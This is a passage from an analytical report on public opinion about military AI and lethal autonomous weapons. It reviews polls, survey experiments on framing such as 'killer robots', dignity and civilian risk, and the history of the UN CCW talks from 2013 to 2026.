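| Mass-killing | "slaughterbots", "swarms", "weapons of mass destruction" | Russell, the Future of Life Institute | Very large numbers of people | A treaty against mass production, or limits on small anti-personnel weapons |
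| Lost-control | "flash war", "black box", "takeover", "Skynet" | Scharre, Altmann and Sauer, Christiano | Everyone a war would reach, or the whole species | Circuit breakers, people in charge of nuclear decisions, secure software, slower AI development |
| Dignity | "moral red line", "digital dehumanisation" | Heyns, Pope Leo XIV, Stop Killer Robots | The quality of being humane | A ban on autonomous weapons that target people |
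| Arms-race | "race", "leadership", "superiority" | American strategy papers and, in a more economic form, Chinese ones | Usually nothing, since the party in danger is a nation | Faster development, more spending, limits on what rivals can buy |

"Human control" could appear in any of the first three rows, with a different meaning in each. When the concern is mass killing, it limits an attack to what the available people can carry out. When the concern is lost control, it means that somebody can stop the machines in time. When the concern is dignity, it means that a person has considered whether another person should die. A sailor who watches an automatic gun and can switch it off has control in the second sense, but may never consider whether the person it fires at should die.

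## What opinion surveys find

Surveys are better evidence of what people believe than counts of news articles, which only show what people can read. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most useful recent survey, which covers much more than killer robots. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online, 1,000 from each of nine countries, between January 28 and March 2, 2026, and had almost finished when the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

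### Six uses of military AI

Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"), with 4 as the midpoint. Three of the uses don't kill anyone: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three are identifying possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during a battle, and running a defense system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The table gives average ratings for three of the six uses and average agreement, also from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

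| Country | Satellite images | Air-strike targets | Autonomous lethal system | "Never" without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
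| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous lethal system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain. An average just above 4 can result from sharply differing answers. American answers were about as spread out as if equal numbers of people had chosen each point, which suggests that Americans were divided rather than indifferent.

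AI targeting support was much less controversial, although it has been linked to many more deaths so far than autonomous weapons have. But respondents weren't told how carefully anyone would check the targets, so their ratings don't show that they would accept a 20-second review.

The last two columns seem to contradict each other. People agreed strongly that machines should never decide who lives or dies without human control, but gave middling ratings to a machine that destroys enemy units by itself. The wording may explain much of this. "Defense system" suggests something like the Phalanx gun, and "enemy units" could be vehicles or drones. Such a system may also have someone on the loop, which many people would call human control. People also find it easier to agree with a principle than to give up a weapon that might protect their own army.

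The averages also leave out everyone who felt unable to judge. The share who chose "cannot assess" for all six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to rate none of the six, so the averages probably somewhat overstate how favorable the public is.

### Who supports military AI

Jungherr and colleagues averaged each person's six ratings to measure support for military AI, then compared people who were alike in the other ways they had measured. Belief in the benefits of AI was most strongly associated with support. People who scored one point higher on that belief rated military AI 0.45 points higher on average. The questions about benefits concerned economic growth, government planning, political parties' contact with voters, and help against threats to humanity's existence, and none mentioned weapons.

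Hawkishness came next, at 0.17. The researchers measured it with statements, for example that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests. Moral objection to autonomous weapons made almost no difference to the average (−0.01).

That last result covers all six uses, and in five of them no machine decides to kill anyone, so a person who accepts the dignity framing has little reason to object to, for example, software that recommends evacuation routes. For the autonomous lethal system alone, a typical difference between people in moral objection (one standard deviation) went with a rating 0.17 points lower, compared with 0.02 points for all six uses together. Belief in AI's benefits still had a much larger effect on the rating of this system, at 0.74 points. Moral objection therefore matters mainly for the autonomous lethal system, and campaigners can't assume that people who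 dislike killer robots also dislike targeting software.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that experience with smart toasters might matter more than fear of killer robots. Their data don't show this, because their model included people's beliefs about AI but not their experience with it. People may also have started with a general liking for new technology and applied it to both toasters and drones.

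Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were also more favorable to military AI. This fits the arms-race framing, but the effect was small, at about 0.05 points for each point of distrust.

### Why worry about AI goes with support

People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favorable to its military use, by 0.10 points for each point on the risk scale. The researchers had expected them to be less favorable. The scale averaged four worries: lost jobs, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters, and existential threats to humanity. In all nine countries, the average answer leaned toward agreeing that unchecked AI could pose existential threats, ranging from 4.85 in Italy to 5.65 in France.

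The effect is small, since a three-point difference in worry is associated with a difference of only 0.3 points in support. But it is unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.12 per point of worry, and it also appeared for the autonomous lethal system. Because the scale combines four worries, this result cannot isolate the effect of fear of extinction.

Jungherr and colleagues offer several explanations. People may think that AI is dangerous because it is powerful, and that their own country needs it if its enemies will have it. In that case, worry would lead them to the arms-race framing. Alternatively, a high risk score may mostly mean that someone considers AI important, for good or ill. People who know more about AI may also see more benefits and more dangers in it.

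Some people may also choose high numbers for almost every question, which could produce small positive correlations between largely unrelated attitudes.

The survey can't show which explanation is right, because each person answered only once and all the explanations predict the same pattern. The researchers didn't ask whether respondents expected rivals to build military AI, or how closely they followed news about AI. Two other results count slightly against rivalry as the main explanation. The link was fairly similar across countries, though fear of a rival should probably matter more in Finland and Taiwan. People with more confidence in international rules were also more favorable to military AI, by the same 0.10, although the researchers had expected more support from people who thought the rules were failing.

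The survey compares worried people with calmer ones, so it doesn't show whether warning people about AI makes them want more military AI.

### The reasons people gave

In May 2013, a few weeks after the public launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the political scientist Charli Carpenter had YouGov survey 1,000 Americans. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that 55% opposed using completely autonomous weapons in war, 26% favored it and 18% were unsure. In the same survey, 53% supported a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to take a life.

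Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops, according to her article for Good Authority, a political science site. Three of the four most common themes among opponents were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. Some feared that terrorists would hack the weapons or that a future tyrant would turn them on Americans, which is close to the mass-killing framing. Very few mentioned a robot uprising. Almost nobody on either side raised Arkin's argument that robots might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers.

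The dignity framing therefore seems to match what many people say when they aren't given a list of reasons. Such answers are better evidence than multiple-choice ones, though people often come up with reasons for an opinion after forming it. Few people wrote about swarms or nuclear crises, which is unsurprising because the question described weapons that fire without a human in the loop and did not include either topic.

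*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2013), Carpenter's first account of the survey, adds that opposition was strongest among active-duty troops, though a sample of 1,000 Americans can't have included many of them. Many people who answered "not sure" also had serious doubts, including one who wrote that it sounded like "the terminator in real life".

In late 2018 Ipsos questioned 18,795 adults in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Overall, 61% opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…* (2019). Opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78%, and support was highest in India, at 50%.

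Among the opponents, 66% agreed that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Fewer worried that the weapons would be unaccountable (54%) or have technical failures (45%). People could choose more than one reason, but the list did not include accidental war, terrorism or mass killing. The poll is good evidence that the moral argument is popular, but it can't show that it is more popular than arguments that weren't on the list.

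### Stories about armed AI in India

A smaller survey in India, where support is unusual, asked which stories about armed AI people knew. Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan describe it in a chapter of the book that Bächle and Bareis edited. YouGov put their questions, in English, to 510 people in January 2023. The best-known story, familiar to 395 of them, was that AI produces more capable weapons, which can attack but also protect the people who made them. The largest share, 35%, said this story had influenced them most, followed by 25% for an uprising by a malevolent AI.

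Many respondents also named Indian films, including *Robot* (2010), in which a scientist builds an android to replace soldiers and a rival installs a red chip that makes it murderous. Unlike Skynet, the android becomes dangerous because of one man's malice, and at the end it apologizes and obeys an order to shut itself down.

In the survey, 57% of respondents said popular culture had influenced their views on regulating such technology. But when the researchers asked how, half of the respondents said they didn't know and another 15% gave unusable answers, some apparently written by AI. People are often poor judges of what has influenced them, so the 57% figure shows that respondents believe films matter but doesn't establish that films changed their minds. The popularity of the hopeful story is consistent with India's support for autonomous weapons, but with no other country for comparison,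 the survey can't show that one caused the other.

### Why the polls are hard to compare

The 2013, 2018 and 2026 surveys don't show that the public has come to accept autonomous weapons, because their questions differed. Recent American polls illustrate the problem. In 2025, Gallup asked about developing the weapons. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, ITIF, a technology policy institute, published *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published *AI Military Use Survey*.

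| Year | Source | What it asked Americans about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Carpenter | The trend toward using completely autonomous weapons in war | 55% oppose, 26% favor |
| 2018 | Ipsos | Using lethal autonomous weapons in war | 52% oppose, 24% support |
| 2025 | Gallup | Developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 48% oppose, 39% support |
| 2026 | Jungherr and colleagues | A defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 out of 7 |
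| 2026 | ITIF | Researching or deploying AI-controlled weapons | 49% research only, 21% deploy |
| 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | 66% yes, 18% no |

A person could consistently oppose using these weapons, support research on them, and accept a system that shoots at an invading army. The question about safeguards also combines two subjects, so someone who cares only about surveillance would answer yes. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, which summarizes the same poll, reports that 75% agree that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. But the alternative was to leave those decisions entirely to AI, which hardly anyone proposes for every such decision.

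The reported level of opposition also depends on how a survey counts people without an opinion. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) uses the same answers to report that 62% of people in 28 countries opposed the weapons and that 75% of those with a firm opinion did.

The best evidence about change over time comes from Ipsos, which asked the same question three times. Opposition was 56% in January 2017, 61% in late 2018 and 61% again two years later, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). The 2018 survey added three countries, but opposition was also 61% without them, so they don't explain the rise.

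Ipsos also raised its upper age limit, from 64 in 2018 to 74 in the next wave. Opposition was 69% among people aged 50 to 74 and 54% among those under 35, so adding older respondents probably raised the average by about a point. Opposition within the age range that both waves covered may therefore have fallen very slightly.

Results for single countries are less stable. In 2017, according to Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, support for using these weapons was 47% in China and 34% in the United States. By the end of 2018 it had fallen to 32% and 24%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain drops that large, but changes in the news or in who joined the online panel could.

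All three waves opened with a statement that the United Nations was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of these weapons. The shared introduction makes the waves comparable, but it may have raised opposition in all of them by suggesting that something was wrong. When Gallup changed the context by asking Americans to suppose that other nations had developed the weapons first, support for developing them rose from 39% to 53%. Axios headlined the result *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), although the question was about other countries in general. Horowitz had already argued in 2016 that opposition depends on such context, a criticism that Carpenter disputed in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016).

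## Experiments on whether wording and context change opinions

Polls with different wordings get different answers, but they usually differ in other ways too, such as the year or the people who took part. In a *survey experiment*, researchers remove those other differences by randomly assigning people to different wordings or scenarios and comparing their answers. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording or scenario must be the reason.

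### The label "killer robots"

When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, critics accused it of frightening people with its name. Gregory McNeal wrote in Forbes that Human Rights Watch was using scare tactics to simplify a complex issue. Carpenter tested the accusation in her 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans. Half read about autonomous weapons in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A second question gave the campaign's name to one half and described it to the other as a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She reported in Duck of Minerva that the differences in answers were small and within the margin of error.

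With 500 people in each group, that margin is about six percentage points. The label could therefore have changed a few minds without Carpenter noticing, but it can't explain why opponents outnumbered supporters by 29 points. She also found no evidence for the opposite worry, that a comic-book name makes people take the issue less seriously. She thought the name did help the campaign get news coverage, which campaigners had told her was the name's main purpose.

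Kevin Young and Carpenter looked at science fiction more closely in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarized for Good Authority. They gave 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and television series, including several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half got the list before the questions about autonomous weapons, to remind them of the films, and half got it afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the label significantly changed opinion among the public as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition further only among the most devoted viewers.

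The result for devoted viewers is the weaker one. Fans were not randomly assigned to watch science fiction, so they may differ from other people in many ways, and an effect found only in a small subgroup is more likely to be due to chance. Young and Carpenter present their test of the label as a more careful version of the earlier one, so the two tests may not be independent.

They conclude that legitimate fears about the weapons explain the opposition better than scaremongering does. The experiment is good evidence that the campaign's name didn't create the opposition, but much weaker evidence about the influence of films. A list of titles adds very little to what people have absorbed over decades. If *The Terminator* had shaped almost everyone's idea of a robot soldier long ago, the experiment would have had the same result, because a reminder would change nothing.

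*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested a stronger warning, though about AI in general. In March 2020 the researchers surveyed 1,936 American adults. Some read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. Participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or film villains such as the Terminator, or no picture. On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, people who read only the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59 and people who read only the alarming one averaged 2.41. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read neither sentence.

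The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the alarming sentence with pictures of the film villains, and highest (2.70) among those who saw the hopeful sentence with pictures of the virtual assistants. The gap probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups of about 120 people each. The highest and lowest of so many small groups would differ by roughly 0.3 points by chance alone.

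### Horowitz, Carpenter and the favorable scenario

Adding facts to a question changes more answers than renaming the weapon does. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of Carpenter's question and got a similar result, with 48% opposed, 38% in favor and 15% unsure. Support rose among other participants in his study when they read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives.

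He also found that people object less to the weapons when adversaries are already developing and deploying them. In a talk covered by The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms suddenly go away in that case. That is too strong, at least as a description of the later Gallup poll that Axios reported, in which nearly half of Americans still did not support developing the weapons when asked to suppose that other countries had already developed them.

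Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience, the standard in the Martens Clause. Carpenter replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that he had tested only contexts that favored the weapons. If she had described weapons that malfunctioned, turned on their masters or slaughtered civilians, she wrote, he would have been the first to object. She pointed to Sarah Kreps's research on polls about drone strikes, many of which assumed that the strikes were legal and effective. When Kreps left out those assumptions, support fell, and it fell further when the questions let people consider civilian casualties.

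Carpenter also argued that conscience differs from opinion. A survey can describe a ticking bomb, promise that torture will find it, and persuade some people to accept torture. She thought this showed when people will set a moral belief aside, not that they lacked it. She noted that 50% of Horowitz's participants still opposed autonomous weapons after reading that they were necessary and effective. That is slightly more than the 48% who opposed them at the start, so the two figures probably come from different questions, and subtracting one from the other would not give the size of the effect.

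In his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz agreed that he had not measured the public conscience and said he had never claimed to. He had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse than others because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them. Nobody knew whether people would still oppose the weapons after hearing a good argument for them. If they had, he wrote, that would have been especially strong evidence for her side.

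He also doubted that a plain question reveals what people really think. Few Americans had considered autonomous weapons, so many of their answers might be what the political scientist John Zaller calls "non-attitudes", opinions made up on the spot. Someone who says they oppose autonomous weapons may object to all weapons. Carpenter's preferred method, asking people to explain their answers, favors those who can put a moral feeling into words.

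Horowitz's design is a fair test of whether a government could win people over, and the results suggest it could win over some. But it tests only half of his broader claim that opinion is malleable. If stories about dead civilians raise opposition as easily as stories about rescued soldiers lower it, a lawyer who wants to know the public conscience must decide which story is closer to the truth, and no survey can settle that question.

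### Accidents, responsibility and dignity

The most thorough experiment so far compares several objections to autonomous weapons. For *Algorithmic Aversion?* (*Security Studies*, 2024), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022. Participants read about a United Nations-backed force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force's commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village. Participants had to choose between a drone whose human pilot picks the target and an autonomous drone for the attack.

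Participants were randomly assigned to five groups. One group read nothing about how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. The others read figures, supposedly from earlier operations, showing either that the two drones were equally risky or that the piloted one was riskier. One of the groups told that the risks were equal also read that officers would be held responsible for any unlawful deaths.

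Only 7% of those who read no figures chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it (the number of people who did divided by the number who didn't) doubled when people read that the risks were equal, then rose about a further tenfold when the piloted drone was somewhat riskier. The table converts these changes into approximate percentages.

| What people read about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
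|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones are equally risky | about 13% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | about 61% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | about 66% |

The last step, from 61% to 66%, was not statistically significant. People seem to have cared about which drone was safer but little about how much safer it was.

People who read no figures evidently assumed that the autonomous drone was riskier. The researchers showed the same scenario to another 300 Americans and asked them to guess the risk of hitting the wrong people. They put it at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. The 7% is therefore a fair guide to opinion when people believe the machine is more dangerous, even though Carpenter could object that the autonomous drone was never the riskier one.

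Nearly nine in ten of those who read that the risks were equal kept the human pilot, although they should have split about evenly if accidents were their only concern. Unless they disbelieved the figures, most people evidently prefer a human decision even when it saves nobody. But a forced choice doesn't show how strong that preference is, because it counts someone who slightly favors the pilot the same as someone who would never accept a machine. The jump in support for the machine from 13% to 61% suggests that for about half the public, the preference mattered little unless the risks were equal.

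About a third of respondents chose the human-piloted drone even when it was much more likely to hit civilians. The absolute version of the dignity argument requires this choice, though some respondents may have made it because they distrusted the numbers.

The promise that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than other respondents to choose one. Sparrow's responsibility gap seems to trouble philosophers more than it troubles the public, although one sentence about accountable officers may not have reassured anyone who was worried about it.

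Researchers can't randomly assign people a belief in human dignity, so Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka measured it a month later among 836 of the same participants. They asked how far people agreed that even terrorists deserve dignity, that only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and that an automatic execution machine would be a worse violation of a prisoner's dignity. Those who agreed more strongly were more likely to have chosen the human pilot. Some of this link is built in, because saying that only humans should kill humans is nearly the same as choosing the human pilot. The link was weaker when the autonomous drone was the safer one.

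In the survey of 1,037 people, 41% said it was less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do it, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. One participant wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands". This objection resembles Heyns's, but campaigners who want to reach such people should probably talk about human decisions and keep the word "dignity" for legal audiences.

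### Moral objections that depend on results

Carpenter contrasted moral beliefs with practical calculations, but a moral belief can also depend on the facts. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) separates two questions that people often confuse: whether someone holds a view as a moral conviction, and whether the view concerns the weapons themselves or their effects. Combining the answers gives four ways of reasoning about the weapons. For example, one person may be convinced that no machine should ever kill, and another equally convinced that an army must not use weapons that endanger civilians. If the machines came to endanger civilians less than soldiers do, the second person could accept them without giving up any principle.

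In two large American election surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents of autonomous weapons had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. These findings fit the drone experiment well. They also mean that a poll in which most people call autonomous weapons immoral doesn't show that those people would oppose the weapons regardless of the evidence.

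Research on older weapons suggests how firm such opposition can become. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 Americans in January 2023 about imaginary military strikes, varying the weapon, its effectiveness and the number of civilians it would kill. Civilian deaths mattered most. But when everything else was the same, people liked nuclear, biological and chemical weapons least, and they often supported a less effective or deadlier strike if it used a weapon they found more acceptable. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons. In the drone experiment, people disliked the autonomous weapon for what it was, but a modest difference in risk outweighed that dislike for many of them, so any taboo is probably much weaker than the one against poison gas.

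All these participants were American, and most of the earlier scenarios involved terrorists, whom people may be readier to see a machine kill. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues addressed both limitations in *Mind over Metal*, a study in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They registered their plan in advance, which keeps researchers from picking the analysis with the best result. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had a similar effect in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026). Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries, as it was in the Ipsos survey that Jungherr and colleagues analyzed.

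According to these results, the claim that machines will kill the wrong people persuades more of the public, but engineers may one day prove it false. When lives are at stake, fewer people hold to the principle that machines must never decide who dies, though better technology can't disprove it. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka recommend that campaigners use both arguments.

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues tested messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms in three experiments with a total of 4,756 Americans. Both moral and non-moral messages persuaded people. The moral messages also made people see the issue in more moral terms, which can make them less willing to compromise, while the non-moral messages made them see it in less moral terms. If the same is true of weapons, a campaign that wins people over on moral grounds may find it harder to persuade them to accept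 a partial ban such as the one the ICRC proposes.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Critics complain that warnings about AI ending humanity draw attention away from the people it is already hurting. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), a September interview with Sparrow, applies the complaint to weapons. Its introduction tried to turn readers from speculation to facts by describing a panic over an AI apocalypse and reminding them that AI was already killing people in Zaporizhzhia and Gaza. Sparrow welcomed the attention, but his comments on Zaporizhzhia partly undercut the headline. The reported civilian deaths seemed newer to him than the drone's capabilities, and he too questioned how autonomous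 it was. He compared it to the Harpy, an Israeli drone that has long been able to circle until an enemy radar switches on and then dive at it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make ordinary people stop caring about present harms. They did not test the same complaint about editors, officials and funders. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

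The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
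| How much present harms would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely present harms are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If the headlines distracted people, the last three rows should be negative. Only the result from the second experiment is (−0.42), and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every kind of outcome, found a small change in the other direction. The researchers tested 69 hypotheses, so one stray result is unsurprising. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

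Hoes and Gilardi designed the third experiment partly to replicate the first two. No outside team seems to have published another replication.

Ratings are a weak test of whether one danger distracts people from others, because a person can rate every danger highly, while a newspaper has limited space on its front page. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly argues that the result counts against simple distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, research money and the attention of regulators. Showing headlines to volunteers can't establish whether talk of extinction crowds out other subjects in those areas.

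The experiments also concern AI in general. The present harms that worried people most were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs, none of which resembles the bombing of an apartment building. To test *Jacobin*'s version of the argument, researchers could show some people headlines about an AI takeover and then ask everyone how much they worry about software that proposes bombing targets. The headlines might even increase that worry by making military AI seem more dangerous in general. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines slightly raised people's estimates of AI's ability to do harm now.

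Another objection to talking about extinction, made by some people who fear it themselves, is that it doesn't work. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for organizations that want stronger rules on AI, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

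They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and, in their view, did influence opinion and policy. They think it did so because people already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and could remember cities in ruins. By that reasoning, a warning about drones should now be easier to convey than one about superintelligence, because millions of people have seen videos of drones hunting soldiers, but their test can't confirm this.

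Kritski and Almeida (2026) take the opposite view in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, arguing that fear of extreme risks helps people accept rules. They point out that fear of nuclear catastrophe built public support for arms control. The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because people feared nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the messages tested in the experiments warned of something that hasn't happened.

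### From a scenario to a real war

Participants in these experiments learn things the public in a real war usually doesn't. In the drone experiment, they read how often each weapon had hit the wrong people. After the bombing of the school in Minab, by contrast, the Pentagon released no findings, and the Israeli army disputes its own officers' account of Lavender. A government that uses autonomous weapons will say they are more accurate, critics will deny it, and most citizens will have no way to check. The jump from 13% to 61% is a reasonable guess at what would happen if nearly everyone believed the government. The effect should be smaller when people hear both sides, though no experiment described here has tested that for weapons.

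A scenario also lasts only a few minutes. Carpenter's example of torture allows a comparison with opinion over a longer period. Stories about ticking bombs raised support for torture in surveys. Real politics also gave people plenty of reasons to change their minds, but according to research she cites by Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and their collaborators, a majority of Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency.

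War could also change opinions more than any survey does. Reading that a weapon would protect American troops affects people less than having a son at the front, and nobody in these experiments had drones flying over their city as they answered. People may also approve of a weapon without approving of a war. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation, found that robotic weapons made no significant difference to Russians' support for an intervention in an imaginary conflict. This is slight evidence against the idea that such weapons make wars easier to start by making them more popular, though a government can also start a war without consulting the public.

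The experiments show which facts matter to people more reliably than they show how many people would approve of autonomous weapons. The risk to civilians changed far more answers than a promise of accountability did, and it mattered in four very different countries. If that holds in wartime, opposition should rise after a well-documented case in which an autonomous weapon kills civilians, and fall if armies can show that such weapons spare them. Pollsters could test this cheaply by repeating the old Ipsos question, word for word, after another incident like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

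## How framing shaped the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

A survey experiment can show that a sentence changed people's answers, but nobody can rerun thirteen years of diplomacy with a different slogan. Anyone who claims that a framing moved governments has to rely on weaker evidence, mainly of four kinds:

- *Words:* A campaign's phrase turns up in official texts. This means little if the phrase is vague enough to cost nothing, and much more if some government fought to keep it out.
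- *Testimony:* People who took part say what persuaded them. But diplomats are often polite about campaigners, and campaigners have to show their donors results.
- *Timing:* Governments change course soon after the framing appears, though something else may have happened in the same months.
- *Comparison:* Campaigns against other weapons used a different framing, or faced different rules, and ended differently. But no two weapons are alike.

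The CCW talks provide some of each.

### How the issue reached Geneva

Researchers were publishing warnings about armed robots by 2004, and in 2009 several of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Governments did very little in response. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in April 2013. Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council a few weeks later. In November 2013 the CCW's members agreed to hold talks, which began in May 2014.

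This timing fits the account in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, where Rosert and Sauer (2020) write that almost all governments credit campaigners with getting the UN to discuss these weapons. Sauer isn't neutral, because he belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped found the campaign. But governments that dislike the talks have no obvious motive to give campaigners that credit.

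All this is good evidence that the campaign mattered, but weaker evidence that its framing did. Rosert and Sauer describe Human Rights Watch and the ICRC as gatekeepers, organizations so well connected that their choice of issues largely determines which weapons other groups and governments discuss. The researchers of 2009 had already made many of the campaign's 2013 arguments. The main change was that a gatekeeper now made them, under a name that newspapers liked. The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, so armed forces were already thinking about the subject, and it might have reached some international forum without a campaign.

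### Science fiction as a shared language

The campaign's name reminded people of well-known films. Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, studied how those films affected the politics by interviewing leading campaigners and observing key campaign events. She drew on constitutive theories, which hold that a story can matter without causing a policy, because it can supply the images and comparisons people use to make sense of an issue.

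The campaign openly used these shared science fiction references. In February 2014 its coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a post on its website about the newly released RoboCop film, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". In May, Human Rights Watch published an article by her about science fiction becoming reality, six days before *The Wall Street Journal* published "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations". The references were useful to diplomats, who had no agreed definition of the weapons, because even a delegate who had never read a paper on autonomy could understand a reference to the Terminator.

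Campaigners for a ban and their opponents both drew on science fiction. The Canadian peace organization Project Ploughshares recalls in *The Machines Aren't Waiting* that in 2014 killer robots seemed closer to science fiction than to anything armies were about to do. Opponents of a ban used the same idea to argue that the talks were premature. Interviews with campaigners can show how and why they used films, but not what governments would have done if the campaign had chosen a less dramatic name.

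### Why the landmine model misfired

Rosert and Sauer compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with two that succeeded, against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. They also refer occasionally to cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. They conclude that campaigners had copied a method that didn't suit autonomous weapons.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
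|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | Killer robots will kill indiscriminately |
| What people could picture | Losing their sight | Photographs of amputees | Mostly films |
| Forum and rule | CCW, by consensus | A separate process that allowed a two-thirds vote | CCW, by consensus |
| Major powers | The United States opposed a ban, then supported it | Russia, China and India stayed away | The United States and Russia can block |
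| Result | Ban in 1995 | Ban in 1997 | Two-year mandate in 2026 |

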